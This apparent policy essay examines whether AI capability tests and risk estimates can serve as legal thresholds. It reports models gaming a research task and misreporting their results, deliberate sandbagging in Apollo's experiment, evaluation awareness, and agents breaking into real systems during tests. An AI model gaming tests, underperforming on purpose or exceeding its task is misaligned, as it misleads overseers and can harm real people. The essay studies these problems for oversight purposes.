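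Even when a test's tasks are sound, the measure of their length can be doubtful. METR judges a task's length mainly by the average time of the people who completed it and ignores those who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A published horizon of 16 hours would become 20 to 24 hours, enough to cross a 20-hour threshold without any change in the model. The ordinary error bars show little of this error. Including the uncertainty in human times widened them by only 14%, because they mostly measure luck in sampling and leave out mistakes that affect every task in the same direction.

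### Prior exposure

A model's score may also be inflated because test answers were in its training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of new questions correctly, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it reproduces all of those answers. It will score 20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%, or 52%, and cross a 50% threshold.

Epoch AI ran into this problem while testing whether models can invent new training methods. The test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was built around SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper a chance to come up with something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

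Neither model came close to matching SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for its method, which slowed training considerably, and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better number, which Fable 5's notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone relying on the models' write-ups would have concluded that both had succeeded.

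By the time Epoch AI finished its report, two newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned the method, but the model had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. A chart of scores by release date would have appeared to show a sharp rise in inventiveness between the summer's models and the autumn's, but much of the rise came from exposure to the published solution.

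Even models that had memorised the paper, or were given its full text, did worse than the original researchers. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

Contamination matters less when testing for some dangers than when ranking models. If a model has memorised a harmful procedure, someone who wants it can get it from the model, whether or not the model could have worked it out. But testers can't infer from a memorised answer whether the model could help when a step goes wrong or the attacker's equipment differs from the textbook's. To test that, they need new problems, which they must keep private and replace often.

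### From the benchmark to the laboratory

Even a clean test with a good harness measures performance on the test. The clearest evidence of the gap comes from biology in 2025.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialisms. A statute covering any model that outscored the average expert on this test would have covered o3.

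*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with 153 novices, which tested whether such help makes a difference in laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use language models or a control group that had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

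In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers estimated from the pooled data that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

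The benchmark could mislead a regulator because someone has already noticed the problem in each question, described it and picked out the relevant details. A novice in a lab has to do all of that before asking the model anything, then judge whether the answer makes sense and carry it out with little practice. If a lack of manual skill holds novices back, better answers won't help them much.

The trial could also mislead in the opposite direction, by missing a real effect. Only about nine participants completed the core tasks, which is too few for a precise comparison. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. If they had doubled the rate, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of showing a significant difference. Even a doubling would be worrying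 when the outcome is a dangerous virus. The participants were also novices, so their results are little guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

The result is also dated, because the best models of December 2026 are far better than those of summer 2025. The trial can't show whether the newer models can help beginners carry out lab work, rather than only answer questions about it. So the reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models didn't enable most beginners to do a virologist's work but likely gave them a modest benefit, which neither "43.8%" nor "no significant difference" conveys.

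### From the benchmark to paid work

Current models show a similar gap in office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It still considers this a failing grade, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter, and a manager would have sent back every piece of work.

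GPT-6 Astra made an elicitation error while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A trigger based on that index would treat them alike. Some results were stronger. For example, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But in research the models tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

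Part of the explanation is that developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes most tests of AI research for concentrating on narrow problems with checkable answers. A model's score on such problems is a fair guide to its ability to hack, where success is also easy to check, but a poor guide to its ability to plan a long campaign with little feedback.

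Users notice when a model's test score doesn't match how well it works for them. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on the benchmark and users' complaints about the model in the same headline.

A model with poor office skills may still be dangerous. Epoch AI's standard is work that an employer would accept without changes, but an attacker can fix mistakes, ignore poor formatting and throw away nine bad attempts to keep the tenth. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. That rate is too low for a client who needs every project finished, but it would be useful to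 a criminal who needs only one success in six or seven tries.

### How much better practice helps

Defenders of evaluations can fairly reply that most of these problems have known remedies, and that other fields regulate using imperfect tests. The remedies work, but some are much more effective than others.

Chance is the easiest source of error to reduce. Increasing a test from 100 questions to 1,000 cuts the risk of misclassifying the 47% model from 31% to 3%. A regulator could also treat any score whose error bars include the threshold as undecided. Private and frequently changed questions reduce contamination, although the SDPO episode shows that a test of whether a model can invent something can become outdated before its designers have written it up. Lawmakers can use published reviews of benchmarks to avoid writing the worst ones into law.

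Elicitation error is harder to allow for, because nobody knows how much remains. On ARC-AGI-3, changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. To allow for an error that large around a 50% threshold, a regulator would have to treat any score above about 17% as a possible pass. Like the safety margins for growth between tests, a margin that wide is workable for companies the law already covers but far too broad for a trigger. Testers can shrink it by trying several harnesses, spending more on each run, letting the developer and an independent group compete for the best score, and publishing every configuration they tried. They can't eliminate it, because the best harness may not have been written yet.

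Combining different kinds of evidence helps most with the problem that test results may not match what a model can do in the real world. Question-and-answer tests, laboratory trials and expert red-teaming have different weaknesses, so a false negative is much less likely if a model does badly on all three and the testers had good reason to want it to succeed. If the results disagree, as those of the virology questions and the laboratory trial did, a regulator can at least see where they conflict.

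Even full access doesn't settle everything. METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain how to combine it. Although its testers were experienced and had unusually good access and a cooperative developer, METR could justify only a range for the pace of progress, from a mild acceleration to a tripling. Other evaluations may give more precise answers, because this question was harder than whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

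## How well can the risk from a model be estimated?

Assessors can describe how a model might contribute to a disaster and which steps it would make easier, but they can estimate the expected harm only roughly. In one detailed estimate of the risk from biological attacks, the top of the 90% range is about 250 times the bottom. Such estimates can help a developer choose safeguards, but regulators can't use them to determine whether a law covers a model unless the legal threshold lies far outside the range.

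### Total risk and added risk

An assessor first has to choose between total risk and *marginal risk*, the part that one model adds. If ransomware costs small firms $10 billion a year and a new model would raise that to $10.5 billion, the marginal risk is $0.5 billion a year. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that already exist without AI. They want it stated as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

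Marginal risk depends on what the assessor compares the model with, which could be a world without AI, competitors' current models or the developer's own last model. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 50 expected deaths a year to the risk from existing models. If ten successive models each add 40, they all pass, and together they add 400. Comparing each model with a world without AI would prevent this, but the tenth developer would then be blamed for help that attackers could already get elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues also warn that including competitors' expected future models in the baseline could let each company justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

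The period matters too, because twelve months would fit a company's planning cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to build. The number of scenarios that a limit covers also matters. The American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about as strict. A developer that assessed one danger and compared the result with a limit meant for three would make its model look safer than it was.

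### Scenarios and stages

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show what a full assessment involves. The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. It multiplies four quantities for each one:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

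The team kept the scenarios narrow because experts can estimate narrow ones more accurately. As a result, the nine scenarios cover only part of the total risk from hacking, and nobody knows how large that part is.

The formula also fails for attacks that don't happen yet. If no amateur attacks the control systems of a uranium plant, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of help from AI still gives zero. The assessor has to guess, without a baseline, how many amateurs would attack with AI's help, and can't make even that guess for an attack nobody has imagined.

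Outside reviewers can catch some omissions. Anthropic limited its February 2026 risk report to a small number of "particularly salient" catastrophic risks, including the risk that its models would automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and pointed out that its argument had missed the possibility that AI might considerably speed up AI research long before it could fully automate it.

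Once assessors have a scenario, they split it into stages. Murray and colleagues do this with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. An expert estimates the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, and multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

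Splitting an attack into steps gives experts questions they know something about, but it doesn't make the overall estimate precise, because small changes to each step multiply. If an attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, or two and a half times as often. An expert who puts each step at 60% when the true figure is 50% will overstate the attack's chance of success by the same factor.

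Assessors also need to know the risk without AI, and the data for that are poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims don't report attacks or never notice them. Figures also go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Murray and colleagues model how attackers would use AI but not how defenders would, because they think attackers will probably adopt it faster. If defenders adopt AI quickly, their estimates will be too high.

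### How much does the model help?

There are no data linking benchmark scores to the number of successful crimes, so assessors ask experts to estimate the connection. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an early attempt. Cybersecurity experts looked at results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and estimated what those results implied for real attacks. They concluded that the models of early 2025 helped attackers slightly and that a model able to solve every challenge would help them meaningfully.

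Murray and colleagues extended the method with a second benchmark, BountyBench. They invited 43 experts to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms, and nine agreed. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their differences and estimated everything again.

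The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. Their disagreement about those three quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some answers were also hard to make sense of. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave identical answers for every level of capability.

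Because the process takes weeks or months, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and the model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

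According to the finished models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to reduce the risk in the other two, government espionage and ransomware against large companies. The reductions may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible given how much the results changed with the kind of expert.

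### How errors multiply

A legal threshold is hard to apply to uncertain risk estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 100 attempts a year, a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that each one succeeds, and each success kills 1,000 people. The model then causes 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 4 to 2,700. A regulator couldn't tell from this estimate whether the model exceeds a threshold of 500 deaths a year.

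The three errors probably won't all be at their largest in the same direction. If each factor of 3 marks a 90% range, the errors are independent, and overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely, the 90% range for the result narrows to 15–670. The chance that the true figure exceeds 500 is then about 8%. But the errors may well not be independent, because an expert who overrates terrorists' skill is likely to overrate both their number and their chance of success.

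The average of these possible results is about 195 deaths, almost twice the central estimate, because the high results are much further from the central estimate than the low ones. Under a threshold of 150, the model would pass on the central estimate and fail on the average, so a statute would have to specify which figure to use. Rare catastrophes widen the gap between the two figures, and Murray and colleagues warn that experts find it hard to account for such events when estimating an average.

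### Estimates of biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection and carry out a plan, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

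The main scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps draw up satisfactory attack plans. It assumes no new safeguards.

| | Without this help from AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
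| 90% range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and made their own estimates. For the scenario with AI, their estimates ranged from 550 to 250,000 deaths a year, with a median of 8,000.

Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At the same value per death, the 90% range in the table's last column runs from about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. As in the invented example, OpenAI's threshold is well inside that range.

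The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

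Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, the risk had risen fivefold before the study was published.

By contrast, the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from models of the same generation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's result. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. Knowing the laboratory work well evidently didn't help people predict how beginners would do.

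This group had also started with a median risk of 0.3% for an epidemic in 2028, though the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After the participants learned the result, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The small change is defensible, because the models of 2028 will be better than those in the trial and because the question included laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. The answers were also much closer together the second time. The trial's evidence may explain some of this, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts and may have moved towards the group.

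A virology test led one panel to estimate the risk at 1.5%, while another panel estimated 0.2% after a laboratory trial of similar models. Nobody will soon be able to tell from experience which estimate is right. Even if no such epidemic occurred, it would take about 200 years to reject a risk of 1.5% a year with 95% confidence. Predictions about trials are useful partly because people can check them within months.

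Experts agree more closely on how much a given AI capability would multiply the risk than on the starting level of risk. Righetti's estimate of the chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, the reviewers' about sixfold, and the Forecasting Research Institute's fivefold. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate of risk roughly doubled. These exercises concern different capabilities, and the institute helped Righetti with the survey, so they don't independently confirm one another. Still, the medians range from about twofold to sevenfold, while estimates of the starting level differ 200-fold. A developer can use such ratios to decide which danger to work on first, but a legal limit on deaths per year requires an estimate of the absolute risk.

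### Allowing for safeguards

Safeguards could cancel most of the added risk, if they work. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguards were also in place. Developers would have to keep their models' weights private and prevent *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. The screening depends on legislators and other companies, so a model's risk can change without its developer doing anything.

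An assessor can multiply a model's estimated risk by the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this factor out, in effect setting it at 100%, because determined attackers could still jailbreak the best models. A developer might argue for 5%, which would make the final estimate 20 times lower.

Safeguards may also be missing where an assessor expects them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The added danger may have been slight, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but any risk estimate that assumed the filters were always on was wrong during that period.

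### Verdicts in words

Developers' published reports avoid some of these problems by giving their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It was also keeping a more powerful model, which it called Model 2, in-house, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

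Anthropic attributed the August change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in its hacking tests. Its best guess of the risk may have gone up, or it may only have become less sure of the same guess. Readers can't tell which from the label, and they can't compare the label with a limit such as one in 10,000. The scale is also coarse, since the rating stayed the same in April even though the risk had risen.

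A reviewer can still check the argument for a risk estimate expressed in words, and METR's review of the February report is the best public example. METR agreed that the chance of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

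By METR's account, the February report would have failed the reasonable-person standard for evidence in the Massachusetts proposal, even though its conclusion was right. A regulator could respond by asking for a better survey. But if the rating had decided whether the law applied, the regulator would have had to either accept a poorly supported rating or reject a correct one.

### How much risk is acceptable?

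Even with a perfect estimate, regulators would need a limit to compare it with. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between these limits, many industries follow the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

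Regulators agree much less about disasters that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the loosest limit on the annual chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths was 100,000 times the strictest. The limits ranged from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

None of these limits transfers easily to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's starting figure of 0.3% a year is 3,000 times the British limit, and it is for an epidemic that would kill at least 100 times as many people. But that figure covers the risk from every laboratory and terrorist in the world, while the British and Swiss limits apply to particular hazards within one country. A legislature would have to decide how much one model may add to the worldwide risk.

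A regulator could choose an acceptable level of risk by copying another industry, looking at the risks people accept in daily life, or weighing costs against benefits. Maritime regulators weighed costs against benefits by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death and applying the same ratio to ships. They used company revenue to measure the benefit, which would work badly for AI if much of its value comes from scientific discoveries that earn the developer little.

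### Why aviation and nuclear power can use numbers

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is far too low to check by observing aircraft in flight. Engineers can instead estimate the failure rate from measurements of how often the parts fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Nuclear engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies in a similar way.

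AI assessors can multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to harm, but they lack the failure data needed to estimate those probabilities. Treating the steps as independent is also harder to defend when someone is trying to cause the harm. Unlike a broken pump, an attacker who gets past a model's filters will try to get past the DNA seller's checks as well.

Even for physical plants, risk estimates depend heavily on judgement. In ASSURANCE, a European exercise, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams largely agreed about which accidents would be worst, but their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed greatly. Regulators can work with such estimates because they can also inspect the plant, require specific equipment and learn from leaks and near misses. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting the same sort of evidence for AI, including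 near misses and small-scale harm.

### Informing decisions without determining them

Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates to determine decisions yet, but they think the estimates can inform decisions. For example, if an estimate exceeded a limit, the developer might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to cancel the release. They also suggest using risk estimates to decide which capabilities should require stronger safeguards, so that day-to-day decisions depend on testing the model for those capabilities.

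Using Righetti's work, a government that considered 14,000 expected deaths a year unacceptable could require stronger safeguards once a trial showed that a model enabled an extra 10% of graduates to synthesise a virus. The government could also do the risk calculation once for the whole industry, using intelligence about terrorists that companies don't have. But developers know more than the government about what their models can do and how people use them, so neither can make a good estimate alone.

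There are reasonable arguments for giving numerical risk estimates more weight. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states a figure. Companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a model could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that is, which can lead to needlessly strict rules. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable. Experts who publish numbers can also see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when they use phrases like "very low" that can mean very different things to different people.

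These are good reasons to make covered developers publish estimates with ranges and assumptions. They are weaker reasons for a strict rule, because a strict rule gives developers a motive to make the numbers small. In the invented example, lowering each of the three figures by a third, well within the range of honest disagreement, cuts the estimate from 100 deaths to 30. Asking separate assessors to estimate each stage would make this harder, since none of them would control the final number. (The next section deals with conflicts of interest.)

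Specialists have held much the same view since before most of these estimates existed. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
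| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Thresholds from other industries may not suit AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them. Participants outside the private sector agreed more strongly that capability thresholds should follow from an unacceptable level of risk (averaging 0.70) than those in it (−0.08). Companies would therefore probably resist even the indirect use of risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

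## Can test results be manipulated, and can outsiders check them?

Developers can lower a model's test results by putting less effort into the tests, and outsiders need deep access to the model to detect this. There is little public evidence that frontier developers do this, but few laws have yet given them a reason to. A law that applied only to models at or above a capability threshold would give them one, because a developer whose model scored one point below the threshold would be exempt.

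### What a threshold rewards

Developers normally want high scores, which help to sell models. A legal threshold gives them the opposite aim for dangerous abilities. Suppose a statute covers every model that scores at least 60% on a hacking test, and a developer expects its next model to score 65%. It has several ways to get below the line:

- If the law allows a choice of tests, it can pick the one its model does worst on.
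- It can spend little on elicitation. GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same puzzle games depending on the set-up, and a developer could report the lowest figure with an honest description of how it got it.
- If it knows the questions, it can train the model to do badly on them while leaving most of the underlying skill intact.
- It can release the model at 59% and improve it later through updates.

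A developer that keeps a model's score at 59% to stay below a regulatory threshold is doing what legislators want if it also limits the model's ability, but not if the ability keeps rising while the score stays the same. Regulators would find it especially hard to punish weak elicitation, meaning testing that fails to bring out a model's full ability, because a developer that wanted a low score and one that was merely bad at testing could submit identical reports.

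Economists often detect this kind of manipulation by looking for firms that bunch just below a threshold, but there are too few frontier models for this method to work well. If ten models scored close to the line and chance alone decided which side each fell on, nine or more would land below it only about 1% of the time, so that pattern would look suspicious. If only four models scored close to the line, all four would land below it by chance about 6% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of manipulation.

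Penalties would also have to be large. Suppose a capability law cost each covered developer $5 million a year and carried California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. One false score would then pay for itself even if the regulator was certain to catch it. With a €15 million fine, which the EU can impose, cheating would stop paying once the chance of getting caught passed about one in three. (This treats euros and dollars as equal and ignores the damage to the developer's reputation.)

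The need to attract customers discourages companies from understating their models' abilities. A company that sells a model for finding software flaws can't easily tell buyers that it is excellent and the regulator that it is mediocre. This deterrent is stronger for hacking tests than for virology tests, because far fewer customers pay for help with viruses.

### What developers have done so far

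The documented cases of manipulation mostly involve developers trying to make their models look more capable. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking, but released a different version to the public. This shows that a developer can prepare a special model for a test, though Meta was seeking a high score rather than trying to hide dangerous capabilities.

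The best-known precedent for deliberately lowering a test result comes from Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles carried software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Volkswagen had to stay under a legal limit and could predict the test procedure. A rule triggered by a model's measured capabilities would put AI developers in the same position. This precedent is a reason for suspicion, but a low score alone does not show that an AI company has cheated, especially since ordinary testing mistakes can produce errors just as large.

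### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, whatever its developer wants. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure.

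The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show that the model was sure, acted differently, or did worse than it could. It does make any effect of suspicion harder to measure, because the obvious method is to compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. At that rate, only 20 of 500 runs would be free of suspicion, and a 50% success rate among them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Those 20 runs might also involve unusual tasks.

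*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's audits used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. Scores reached the level that indicates an effect on a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The 43% would include cases where the model became more careful under test as well as cases where it became lazier.

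A model's behaviour can change a lot when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

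OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour.

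These findings all concern behaviour. Capability tests are different because testers seldom try to disguise them. A model given a hacking challenge or a multiple-choice question about viruses will usually recognise that it is being tested and still try to pass. Recognising the test lowers its capability score only if the model also has some reason to do badly and acts on it.

In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave several models documents stating that a high arithmetic score would lead to the removal of that skill. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately gave wrong answers. This staged experiment shows that models can underperform on purpose, but not that they do so in ordinary evaluations. The same problem could affect capability triggers, because a statute that restricts models with high scores would be public, and future models would probably learn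 about it in training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It says the argument could fail if the models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Testers can look for deliberate failure by comparing a model's scores with its performance in ordinary work, or by training it further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps suspiciously. They can also read its written reasoning, but AISI found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The 96% figure is therefore a good reason to distrust reassuring results from behaviour tests, but a much weaker reason to distrust capability scores.

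### What an outside check requires

To verify a capability score, an outsider first needs access to the model, usually in a version that the public never gets. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so a tester using an ordinary account would measure the model's refusals rather than its capabilities.

The tester also needs to know how the developer trained the model. Otherwise, no outsider can tell whether the training data included the test answers, or whether the developer trained the model to fail. A list of every test set-up the developer tried would show whether it had reported its best result or its worst.

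Outside checks also require time and skilled people. One set of METR's software tasks takes a week or two, and a biology assessment needs virologists as well as people who know how to get the best out of a model. A classified test like the one in the federal order is harder to staff, because the officials with security clearance may not be the people with those elicitation skills.

Handing over an unrestricted model is also risky. All four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. In a separate incident at AISI, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation activity only around the start of October, after tightening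 internet access and adding real-time monitoring. A regulator that relied on AISI alone would have had none of those hacking evaluations during the pause.

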